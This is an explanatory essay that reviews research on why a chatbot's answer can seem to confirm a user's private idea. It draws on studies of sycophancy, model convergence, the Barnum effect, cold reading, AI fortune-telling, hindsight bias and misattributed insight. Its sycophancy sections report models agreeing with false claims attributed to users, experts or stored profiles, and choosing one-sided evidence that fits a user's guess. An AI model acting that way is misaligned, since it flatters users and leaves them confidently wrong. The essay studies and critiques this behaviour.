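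Uploaded files can influence a model more than the user's own opinion does. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models followed the same false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's belief. When the user and a trustworthy-looking source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. If the researcher attaches notes in which a senior colleague blames the freezer, the chatbot may agree more readily than if she had blamed it herself.

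This kind of echo need not involve flattery. In another test, researchers told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The models followed the user's false belief at about the same rate in both cases.

### What the AI remembers about the user

Earlier conversations and stored profiles are harder to keep track of, because the user may have written the relevant words weeks ago. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), assistants can draw on past chats, instructions users enter in their settings and data from other apps.

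The best evidence on opinions that users leave out of the prompt comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration or taxes. The request contained no opinion. Each student saw one explanation written with access to their conversations and one written without, and rated how closely each reflected their political views.

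Access to the conversations made no significant difference overall, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. The researchers checked this by having the model guess and the student rate the guess. When the model could infer the student's politics, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale than when it couldn't. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. An AI can therefore produce a cued match to an opinion the user left out of her question, but only if something else she wrote reveals it. The study was small, and political outlooks are probably easier to infer from two weeks of chat than a specific suspicion about a freezer.

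Jain and colleagues also tested advice about personal conflicts, adapted from online posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted how often models failed to suggest that the user was at all at fault. A summary of the user's past conversations, given with an instruction to personalise, raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly for GPT-5.1. For the first three, the full conversations had much smaller effects than the summary, so the instruction to personalise may account for much of the increase. Conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised the rate for some models, including by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout.

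Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences in an experiment. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a claim, and added different material before the message. When that material was a one-paragraph profile of the matching user, models agreed with claims they should have corrected 6.97 percentage points more often on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

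A profile of the wrong user had little effect on inappropriate agreement, so the mere presence of a profile didn't cause the increase. Length didn't cause it either, because a long technical conversation about mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Conversations with personal content raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they were someone else's. The profile also had less effect when a long technical conversation separated it from the message, with the models only 2.42 points above their starting rate.

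The experiment shows that personal details can make a model more agreeable, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The users were fictional, and the messages were meant to tempt the model to agree. Each message also stated the claim, so the profile strengthened an existing cue. Because the researchers wrote each message to suit its user, a matching profile may have made the claim seem more in character.

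For a typical user, the differences between models matter more than an average increase of seven points, which would lower the chance that she is right when the AI agrees with her by only a few points. That chance falls further if she uses one of the more susceptible models with its memory switched on, and she can't tell from the answer that it has.

### Matches on the obvious next idea

Even an independent match is weak evidence if a researcher and a model that have learned from the same literature would nearly always suggest the same next step.

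In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores for answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer returned exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

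Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the convergence. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and such answers have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 because they share a topic and a format. Some convergence remained, since the original answers passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did. But neither team collected answers from people, so this work doesn't show whether models are more alike than humans would be.

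For a user who is impressed by a match, how often models would have given her answer anyway matters more than whether they are unusually uniform. When the critics asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river and only 2.9% used a glacier. A writer who had privately thought of a river should therefore expect to find it in the reply, while one who had thought of a glacier would have some reason to be surprised by a match. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and metaphors can't be true or false, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to scientific hypotheses. But the same reasoning applies when a scientist suspects contamination, which a chatbot may suggest for almost any odd laboratory result.

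Convergence also limits what a user learns from asking a second chatbot, which may give the same obvious answer as the first for the same reasons.

### An AI that picks examples to fit the guess

When the AI supplies evidence as well as a verdict, it can mislead the user without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths began their number-puzzle study with a mathematical account of how this happens.

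In one model, a person considers several possible rules and gives each a probability. She tells the chatbot her current guess, receives an example and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a rule becomes more probable if the example was more likely under it than under its rivals. If the chatbot ignores her guess and draws examples from the true rule, her beliefs will move toward the truth as she sees more of them. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from the rule she guessed. She doesn't know this, so she treats each example as evidence about the true rule.

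A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule for number triples. She thinks "even numbers that go up by 2", which allows 10 triples, and "any even numbers", which allows 100 including those 10, are equally likely. She guesses the first, but the second is true. The chatbot favors her guess and shows her one of the 10. If she assumes the triple was picked at random from those the rule allows, it had a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under her guess and a 1 in 100 chance under the other rule. She therefore becomes 91% sure of her guess, and a second such triple makes her 99% sure. An unbiased chatbot would have had a 90% chance of refuting her guess with the first triple.

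Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all users, beliefs don't move at all:

average of P(rule given old and new examples) = P(rule given old examples)

In the simplified case, half the users guess the narrow rule and become 91% sure of it. The other half guess the broad rule and see triples drawn from all 100. Nine times out of ten, the triple rules out the narrow rule. Otherwise it makes them 91% sure of the narrow rule, so their average confidence in that rule is 9%. The average across all users is still 50%, so as a group they know no more than before, even though nearly all of them are surer.

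In the experiment, each participant went through three rounds with GPT-5.1, stating a guess and rating their confidence in it from 0 to 100 each time. The researchers gave the chatbot one of five sets of instructions:

- choose triples that fit the participant's guess
- choose triples that contradict the guess
- show random even triples from a fixed list
- praise the participant's thinking, with no guidance on triples
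- run the task, with no guidance on either (the ordinary chatbot)

All the triples were meant to obey the true rule.

Participants found the rule most often with random triples (29.5%), followed by contradicting triples (14.1%), praise (11.8%), confirming triples (8.4%) and the ordinary chatbot (5.9%). Confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming triples and 5.4 with the ordinary chatbot, but fell by 20.6 with contradicting triples and 56.8 with random ones. Most people in every group were wrong at the end, so the groups that lost confidence judged their own knowledge more accurately.

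The ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction to please anyone, had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Confirming and contradicting triples clearly differed in their effects on confidence, but the difference in their effects on finding the rule was too small to rule out chance. Contradicting someone's guess may help less than expected because it can leave a similar mistake uncorrected. For the guess "increases by 2", the researchers' example of a contradicting triple was 2-8-14, which still suggests that the numbers must go up in equal steps.

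More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), perhaps because the task was frustrating. Even if all the dropouts had failed, about a quarter of the random group would have found the rule, far more than in any other group. It is unclear how closely a number puzzle with nothing at stake resembles a real research problem. The ordinary chatbot may also have misread a stated guess as a request for examples, in which case its choice of triples had little to do with flattery.

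Participants in the experiment typed their guesses, which also suggests that the danger begins when a user reveals her guess. The researcher's first question described her own experiment neutrally, so the chatbot couldn't have selected its list to fit a suspicion she hadn't revealed. If she replies, "that's what I thought, what else points to contamination?", she reveals her guess. Every further reason the chatbot gives may be true and still be one-sided, yet she will feel that evidence is mounting for something the AI had suggested on its own.

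### Does it help to know about echoing?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used computer simulations to test whether knowing that an AI may echo them protects users.

The researchers simulated a user who begins undecided between two answers. In each round, she voices an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent evidence. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false answer.

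Hardly any users ended up sure of a falsehood with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the unsuspecting users did, because the chatbot confirmed whichever opinion they voiced first. Making the chatbot truthful, so that it could select evidence but not invent it, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users ended up sure of a falsehood than with an impartial chatbot.

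The researchers then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often from its replies. She did much better, but when between 10% and 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, it still misled her more often than an impartial one would have. Above 50%, the sycophancy became obvious and she discounted it. A truthful chatbot that selected its evidence misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect.

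The risk to the informed user is smaller than the paper's title suggests. If her assumptions are correct and she starts from even odds, Bayes' rule implies that she will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chance will sometimes mislead her, but she won't be systematically overconfident. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase in risk affects many people when a billion use chatbots.

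Real users are in a weaker position, because knowing that chatbots sometimes echo people doesn't tell them whether this answer was an echo. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that her prompt revealed her suspicion, and that if it did, any chatbot would agree with her. She pastes the same prompt into three different chatbots, each 80% accurate, and all three say that the samples are contaminated. If she ignores the possibility of echoing, she will go from 70% sure to 99%. The correct figure is 78%, the same as if she had asked only one chatbot and it had agreed. The second and third answers are further evidence of contamination, but they also make it more likely that the prompt revealed her suspicion, which weakens all three answers as evidence. Here the two effects cancel out. If she could establish that the prompt didn't reveal her suspicion, and the chatbots didn't share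 one another's mistakes, the same three answers would justify 99%.

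## Why do general statements feel like personal insight?

Readers fill in the details of a general statement from their own lives or work, and then credit the statement with them. An AI's answer can therefore seem to match a user's unstated idea even if the prompt contained no hint of it, because the wording would fit almost any idea the user might have.

Most of the evidence comes from research on the Barnum effect, which the psychologist Paul Meehl named in 1956 after the showman P. T. Barnum. In these studies, people judge vague descriptions of their own personality. The descriptions don't depend on anything the participants have told the researchers, so the studies are closer to the problem of unstated ideas than most advice experiments are.

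### Forer's classroom experiment

In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test and promised each a short description based on the results. A week later he gave them all the same description, which he had taken largely from an astrology book sold at newsstands. Its 13 statements included "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you" and "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." Others covered both sides of a trait, such as being sociable at times and reserved at others.

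The students rated the description's accuracy from 0 to 5 before they learned that everyone had received the same one. The average rating was 4.3. According to Dickson and Kelly's 1985 review, *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, nobody gave it less than 2 and only five students gave it less than 4.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) compared general statements about personality to the observation that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so doesn't help tell one from another. Forer's students were right to call the description accurate, since most people want others to like them. The mistake is to treat that accuracy as a sign that the test has discovered something about the person who took it.

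DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes* quotes Forer's remark that each person combines traits that "can be found in everyone, but in varying degrees". "You are sometimes shy" is therefore uninformative, but "you are too shy to speak in meetings" is informative if true, because it could have been false.

Later groups responded similarly. In *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, psychology undergraduates rated this kind of description above 80 out of 100 on average. Personnel managers judge people for a living, but when the psychologist Ross Stagner gave a group of them generic feedback after a personality test in 1947, more than half called it accurate.

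The effect can also make people trust a machine. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* describes experiments in which the researchers wanted participants to take a fictitious algorithm seriously. They asked participants dummy personality questions, then showed everyone the same vague report. Participants rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9.

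### What makes the effect stronger

People rate a description of themselves higher if they think somebody made it for them. They also prefer favourable descriptions, and are more willing to accept unfavourable ones from a high-status professional. *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* reports that the effect is stronger when the source seems scientific and the procedure professional. People who received favourable descriptions also thought the source was more skilful, according to the literature review in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis by Eunhae Lee.

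A chatbot's answer often meets several of these conditions. It responds to the user's own question, reads like an expert's work, and may begin by praising the question.

But believing that something is personal doesn't always raise its rating. Lee cites an experiment in which people rated personalised film recommendations slightly lower than others, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Personalisation may not have helped because a recommendation names a particular film, which leaves the reader little to fill in.

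### The unmeasured moderator

A research suggestion can leave the reader to fill in much of the detail. Suppose a psychologist finds that a memory exercise helped people in her first study but not in her second. She suspects that sleep explains the difference, because the second group took part during exam week. She asks a chatbot why the results might differ, without mentioning sleep, and it answers that "the effect may depend on an unmeasured moderator" (a factor that makes an effect stronger or weaker). She thinks of sleep at once and feels that the chatbot has understood her problem.

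Ten psychologists with ten different hunches could each feel that the answer matched their own, as with the vague remark about how the samples were handled.

The answer is some evidence that the difference between the groups is real, rather than the result of chance or a mistake in the analysis. Suppose she had thought there was a 60% chance that some moderator was responsible, and a 30% chance that it was sleep. If the answer justifies raising the 60% to 80%, sleep should rise only to 40%, still half of the total, because the answer doesn't favour any particular moderator. If she comes away 70% sure that it was sleep, she has added most of the increase herself.

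Suppose the chatbot had instead answered that "the exercise may only help people who slept well". This would have matched the hunch of one of the ten psychologists. It could easily have been wrong, and a reader would know what to measure from it. If nothing in the prompt pointed to sleep, the match would be some evidence for her idea in particular. The suggestion would add little to her work, but it might be very useful to a colleague who had thought only of age.

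The general answer could still help her indirectly by prompting her to list possible moderators and think of one she hadn't considered. The chatbot would then deserve credit for a useful prompt, but not for identifying the moderator.

### Cold reading

Subjective validation is the tendency to accept a statement as correct because it has some personal meaning. Psychics and stage performers exploit it through cold reading, a set of techniques for appearing to know things about a stranger. The performer makes guesses that are likely to fit, watches how the person reacts, develops the guesses that succeed and moves quickly past the others. The person being read makes most of the connections between the guesses and her life.

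The television medium Tyler Henry asked the celebrity Ross Mathews, "Bambi, why am I connecting to Bambi?" Mathews explained that his father, a hunter, wouldn't shoot deer because of the film. In an interview afterwards, Mathews found it strange that Henry had known this about his father, though Henry had only mentioned Bambi and Mathews had supplied the rest. The sceptics Mark Edward and Susan Gerbic compared four of Henry's sittings with what the sitters later remembered, and found that all four sitters had credited him with statements he never made. People can also misremember in the opposite direction and claim ideas they never had.

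Broad guesses, such as the unmeasured moderator, carry over to chatbots most directly. A long list of specific possibilities can work the same way, as when a performer rapidly lists names and illnesses until someone in the audience recognises one.

A chatbot can't see the psychologist's face, but it can use her next message. If she replies, "yes, I did wonder about sleep", the chatbot can then discuss sleep in detail. By the end of the conversation, she may remember the chatbot as the one that raised the subject, as Mathews did with his father and the deer.

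Misses can also disappear without anybody hiding them, because the conversation tends to follow whichever suggestion the user takes up.

All of this can happen without the chatbot intending to deceive anyone or having any strategy. Unlike a psychic, a chatbot also leaves a written record, so the psychologist can scroll up and check whether she or the chatbot first used the word "sleep".

### Fictitious predictions from an AI

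Lee's thesis tested how people respond to a supposedly personal prediction from an AI. The analysis covered 238 people recruited online. They gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played an investment game, in which they divided an imaginary $10,000 among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. Lee and colleagues told them they would receive personalised predictions about their future investing, based on astrology, their personality and an AI's analysis.

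The researchers had written the predictions in advance. Half the participants read that they were likely to invest rationally and earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. Each person received three predictions, which made the same claims and differed mainly in an introduction that suited the supposed source. Participants then rated each prediction on a seven-point scale.

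The table shows the study's estimates for the AI predictions, adjusted for differences between participants.

| Rating | Negative prediction | Positive prediction | Difference in points | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3.83 | 5.20 | 1.37 | 36% |
| Personalisation | 3.88 | 5.50 | 1.62 | 42% |
| Reliability | 3.39 | 4.30 | 0.91 | 27% |
| Usefulness | 3.72 | 4.53 | 0.81 | 22% |

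The differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on how the researchers number the scale. If the scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would give a 56% increase in personalisation. On either scale, people rated a flattering prediction as more personal, although neither version of the prediction had anything to do with them.

People also rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones, but rated the personality-based predictions about as valid as the AI ones. Positive predictions had a similar advantage for all three sources, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to AI. People who were more interested in their future investing found the predictions more valid, whatever the source. This was only a correlation, but the same may be true of scientists, who are usually very interested in their own research questions.

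The predictions were less vague than Forer's statements, since "rational" and "impulsive" are close to opposites. The negative predictions scored slightly below the middle of the scale, which suggests that people don't accept just any personal-sounding text. They may have preferred the positive predictions because these were pleasant, or because they matched what people already thought of themselves. Someone who privately considers herself a careful investor would find "rational" both flattering and accurate. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers didn't ask participants beforehand how they saw themselves.

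### Fortune-telling with chatbots

Fortune-telling is probably the everyday use of chatbots that most resembles Forer's classroom experiment. It has become popular in China, where users typically enter their date and time of birth and ask a model such as DeepSeek to act as a master of a traditional method.

In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 23,340 comments about AI divination from the social media platform Xiaohongshu. About 43% expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Believers often pointed to how well a reading fitted their lives. One, who was studying financial management and ran new media for a student council, was impressed that DeepSeek had suggested a career in finance or social media.

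Li and colleagues attribute such reactions partly to the Barnum effect and partly to people remembering the hits and forgetting the misses. But some hits were specific. One commenter was amazed that the AI correctly mentioned a change of school in fourth grade. Chance can explain some of these cases. If one person in 50 changed school that year and DeepSeek told 10,000 users that they had, it would be right about 200 of them, and those 200 would be more likely to post about it than the other 9,800.

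The 43% is weak evidence of how many users believe their readings. Li and colleagues note that people who are already sceptical rarely join these discussions, that people are more tempted to post successes than failures, and that the platform promotes sensational posts. Some bias also runs the other way, because human fortune-tellers used the comments to disparage DeepSeek and advertise their own services.

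People can also enjoy a reading without believing it. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,045 posts from Xiaohongshu and Weibo. About 61% were positive about AI fortune-telling, but 28% expressed trust in the results and 36% were sceptical.

The researchers also interviewed 20 users, one of whom clearly filled in the details of a general statement. The AI had advised this user to "pay attention to your kidneys", which the user took to mean not staying up so late. That may be good advice, but the user supplied the useful part. Another interviewee was already leaning towards staying in the same department at work, and felt surer after the AI's reading favoured staying. This resembles a match with an unstated idea, although the paper doesn't report whether the prompt revealed the preference.

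Seventeen of the 20 users noticed that the AI tailored its answers to their tone and expectations, and seven found the results vague. Some welcomed the tailoring because it gave them confidence.

In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 users and studied 1,842 posts and comments. Some users repeated a question until they liked the answer. One business owner said he had the AI tell his fortune "again and again until I'm happy with it". He discarded the misses himself, so the AI didn't have to steer past them as a psychic does. Other users were unimpressed, including one who complained that the AI always gave encouragement such as "stay hopeful", which was nice but didn't move her.

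Both interview studies were small, and most of their participants were young women. Like the study of comments, they didn't compare a person's reading with one made for somebody else, so none of the three can show how much of the apparent accuracy was due to the Barnum effect.

### How far the comparison goes

None of these studies tested vague research suggestions, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect for those. Forer's students were judging descriptions of themselves, and nobody could easily correct them, whereas the psychologist can measure sleep and find out whether it matters. Experts may also be quicker to notice that a remark about moderators would apply to almost any pair of conflicting studies. But they also have more hunches and examples with which to fill in a vague suggestion, which could make the effect stronger.

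A more important difference is that current models often give specific, correct suggestions. A chatbot with a full account of both memory studies might well suggest sleep and be right. The hypothesis that Google's Co-Scientist gave the team of microbiologists was specific too. A user may still overrate such a suggestion, but not because of the Barnum effect.

People can also recognise real personalisation to some extent. Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss relationships with an AI model over repeated sessions. Participants rated models that had information about them as more personalised than a model without it, by 0.67 standard deviations when the information came from the model's memory and 0.79 when it came from a survey. Whether an answer feels personal therefore depends partly on its content, although Forer showed that an answer can feel personal even when nothing in it is.

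A high rating alone can't show which of these is happening. Suppose the psychologist gives the chatbot's answer 6 out of 7 for insight. Researchers could show similar psychologists an answer written for somebody else's conflicting studies, while letting them believe it was written for their own. If these psychologists rate it 5.8 on average, her 6 probably has very little to do with the specifics of her problem, as the Barnum effect predicts. If they rate it 3, the effect can't explain most of her rating. Researchers could also mix the answer to her question with decoys and ask her to pick it out.

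Another sign would be that psychologists with different hunches all said the same sentence matched theirs. To check this, researchers could ask each psychologist to underline the words that expressed her idea. If her idea was about sleep and she can underline only "unmeasured moderator", she supplied the part about sleep herself.

Her rating can pass these tests even if the answer gave her no real insight. If an answer just repeated a hint about sleep from her prompt, she would still rate it far higher than one written for somebody else, and she could underline the word "sleep" in it.

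## Can a suggestion seem to match an idea you never had?

It probably can. People judge that "I was already thinking that" after reading a suggestion, when it has affected what seems obvious to them and what they remember. In experiments, people who learn how something turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought it was beforehand, and a sudden feeling of insight can make new words seem familiar.

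If the researcher felt only a vague unease before she read the word "contamination", she can no longer check what she was thinking then. She can only search her memory with the word already in mind, and the word may remind her of a sample that looked cloudy. She may then say "I was already thinking that", and so would a colleague who really had suspected contamination. Nobody could tell the two reports apart unless both people had written down their suspicions beforehand.

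### What people think they would have known

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic 1975 experiments on hindsight bias. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for most of these students that sentence was false.

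Students who read that an outcome had happened considered it more probable than students who read no outcome. The difference appeared in all 24 comparisons and averaged 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who read no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21%. Students who read that the British had won gave the British 57%, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave the Gurkhas 38%.

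The outcome also affected which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, the cloudy sample may seem important to the researcher only after she has read about contamination.

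Some of the rise in probability may be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws produce two of each and the fifth is blue, a person should think blue was somewhat more likely than she did before. A researcher can likewise learn from an AI's suggestion.

But learning from an outcome shouldn't change a person's account of what she would have thought without it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

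These experiments compared different groups, so they don't show that any individual misremembered her own view. A related study, also by Fischhoff and Beyth, shows that people do. Just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, participants estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened.

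Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect (d = 0.60, six-tenths of a standard deviation). Two later attempts, which also examined depressive symptoms, found no reliable effect. The evidence for hindsight bias doesn't depend on this one experiment, since more than 800 papers had covered the bias by 2012. But a shift of about ten points is only a rough guide to its size.

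Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied a case closer to the researcher's, in which people learn the results of scientific studies. Their participants read about experiments with more than one possible result. Some learned the first result, while others only considered what it might be. Those who learned it were more confident that further trials would produce the same result. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues also replicated this finding, with 608 people and a smaller effect (d = 0.40). People who find a result unsurprising once they know it may conclude that the study wasn't worth doing, and a chatbot's user may likewise decide she could have written the answer herself.

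These experiments differ from reading a chatbot's answer in two important ways. The participants learned what had happened, or thought they had, while the researcher reads only that contamination is one of five possible explanations. This probably distorts her memory less. The participants also judged outcomes that the experimenters had listed for them. The researcher has to judge whether contamination would have occurred to her at all, which may be harder to do accurately.

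### Ease and repetition

People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. Repetition can make a statement easier to take in, and psychologists call the resulting rise in belief the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Their ratings of truth rose for the repeated statements but not for the new ones. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found a similar effect without repetition. Their participants were more likely to judge a statement true when it was printed in a colour that was easier to read.

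A researcher who has worried about contamination for a week has in effect repeated the idea to herself many times. When she reads it in an AI's answer, it may therefore seem truer than an equally good explanation she has never considered. She could then overrate the suggestion even if she correctly remembers having had the idea.

An idea that is easy to process can also seem like one you already had. Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which people took the ease of processing something as a sign that they had produced it themselves. They suggest that chatbots could create especially strong illusions of authorship because they write so fluently. Their own experiment didn't compare fluent with awkward text, so this is a prediction. Repetition within a conversation might add to the illusion. If the chatbot mentions contamination in its list, its advice and its summary, the idea will feel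 familiar by the end, and the researcher may forget that it became familiar only minutes ago.

### The feeling of insight

A suggestion that matches a half-formed thought may also produce an "aha" moment, a sudden, pleasant feeling that something makes sense. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested whether this feeling could make people believe an unrelated claim.

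Participants saw an unfinished claim, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the scrambled letters "oinliusl" below it. They had 15 seconds to work out the missing word, "illusion". They then saw the full claim, rated its truth from 1 to 12, and reported whether solving the anagram had given them an aha moment. Other participants read and rated the full claims without solving anagrams. Solving an anagram has no bearing on whether free will is an illusion, so it should not have affected the ratings.

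The group with anagrams gave higher ratings, averaging 6.62 compared with 5.75 for the group without. Within the anagram group, people rated claims at 7.21 on average when they reported an aha moment and 6.35 when they didn't. The same team repeated the experiment with a second sample of 1,500 people and found similar differences. Ease of processing can't easily explain these results, because a claim with a scrambled word is harder to read than a complete one.

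After dropouts and exclusions in the first two samples, the researchers analysed only about half as many people with anagrams as without, and the people who remained may have been unusual. In a second experiment, they made the conditions equally difficult and added a ten-second delay between anagram and claim for some participants. Average ratings were 6.94 without the delay and 5.98 with it, about the same as for people who had rated the claims before solving anything. Aha moments raised the ratings by 0.94 points without the delay but by only 0.18 with it, an increase that could be due to chance.

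Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that people misattribute the feeling of insight to whatever claim is in front of them at the time. But the delay group also solved the anagram without seeing the unfinished claim, whereas the other participants completed the claim themselves, which may be part of why they believed it. Participants also reported their aha moments only after rating the claim, so belief might have prompted some of the reports. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the most believable claims didn't produce more aha moments than the least believable ones.

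An aha moment can also make something new seem old, which is closer to claiming an idea one never had. Peynircioğlu, Wong and Tatz (2026), in *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition*, had students study a list of words and later say which words in a test had been on it. Some test words appeared as anagrams, which students had to solve first. The results of the first experiment, which analysed 40 students, were as follows.

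| How the word appeared in the test | Said "yes" when it had been on the list | Said "yes" when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word | 68% | 35% |
| Anagram, solved without an aha moment | 60% | 41% |
| Anagram, solved with an aha moment | 81% | 56% |

After an aha moment, students claimed to remember more than half of the words they had never studied. Peynircioğlu and colleagues suggest that people know insights are memorable and wrongly infer that anything that comes with an aha moment must already be in memory. The effect was similar in a second experiment, where the anagram was of an unrelated word. The researcher might likewise have an aha moment on reading "contamination" and take it as a sign that she had suspected it all along.

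Earlier parts of a conversation could make such a jolt more likely. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) exposed people to words related in meaning to a particular answer, then gave them an anagram that looked as if it spelled that answer but didn't. This reliably produced aha moments for wrong solutions. The false insights felt weaker than true ones but were associated with false memories of the wrong word.

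Trusting an aha moment is sometimes justified. In *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), 100 people worked on puzzles that involved finding a word that goes with three others. They rated the strength of their insight from 0 to 10, and the odds that their answer was correct nearly doubled with each extra point. The feeling was a much poorer guide when the same people thought of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. Their own creativity ratings rose by 0.27 points on a five-point scale with each extra point of insight, but independent judges' ratings rose by only 0.08.

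McGuinness and colleagues found a similar difference in diaries kept by 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. On a seven-point scale, writers' ratings of the creativity of their aha ideas fell from 5.07 on the day to 4.59 six months later, while physicists' ratings rose from 3.98 to 4.45. The researchers attribute this to physicists more often working on problems with a single answer, although the two groups differ in many other ways. If they are right, the feeling is more trustworthy for diagnosing a fault in an experiment than for choosing a research direction.

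All the people in these experiments were solving puzzles or rating their own ideas. None of the experiments measured whether reading a chatbot's answer, which takes less effort, produces the same feeling. It seems plausible that it would for a researcher who has been puzzling over a result for days, since the chatbot may supply the missing piece much as the anagram supplied the missing word.

### Losing track of whose idea it was

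The researcher's memory of the conversation can also change afterwards. Psychologists call it unconscious plagiarism when people present somebody else's idea as their own without realising it. In 1989, Brown and Murphy had small groups take turns naming examples of categories such as musical instruments. When participants later tried to recall their own examples or think of new ones, they sometimes gave examples that others in the group had named. Zindulka and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Landau and Marsh, in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's answers, and later confused the sources of many of the words.

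Zindulka and colleagues' own experiment did the same for AI, and its design could detect errors in both directions. Participants produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. For half the ideas and half the sentences, they used a chatbot and had to paste in its text. A week later they saw the sentences again. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording had come from them alone or with AI support.

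| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 85 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79 |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80 |
| AI | Person | 38% | 80 |

When the AI had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, people wrongly claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. When these roles were reversed, they credited the AI with their own idea 36% of the time. They were only slightly less confident in these mixed cases than when they had done everything themselves, and their confidence was not a useful guide to whether they were right.

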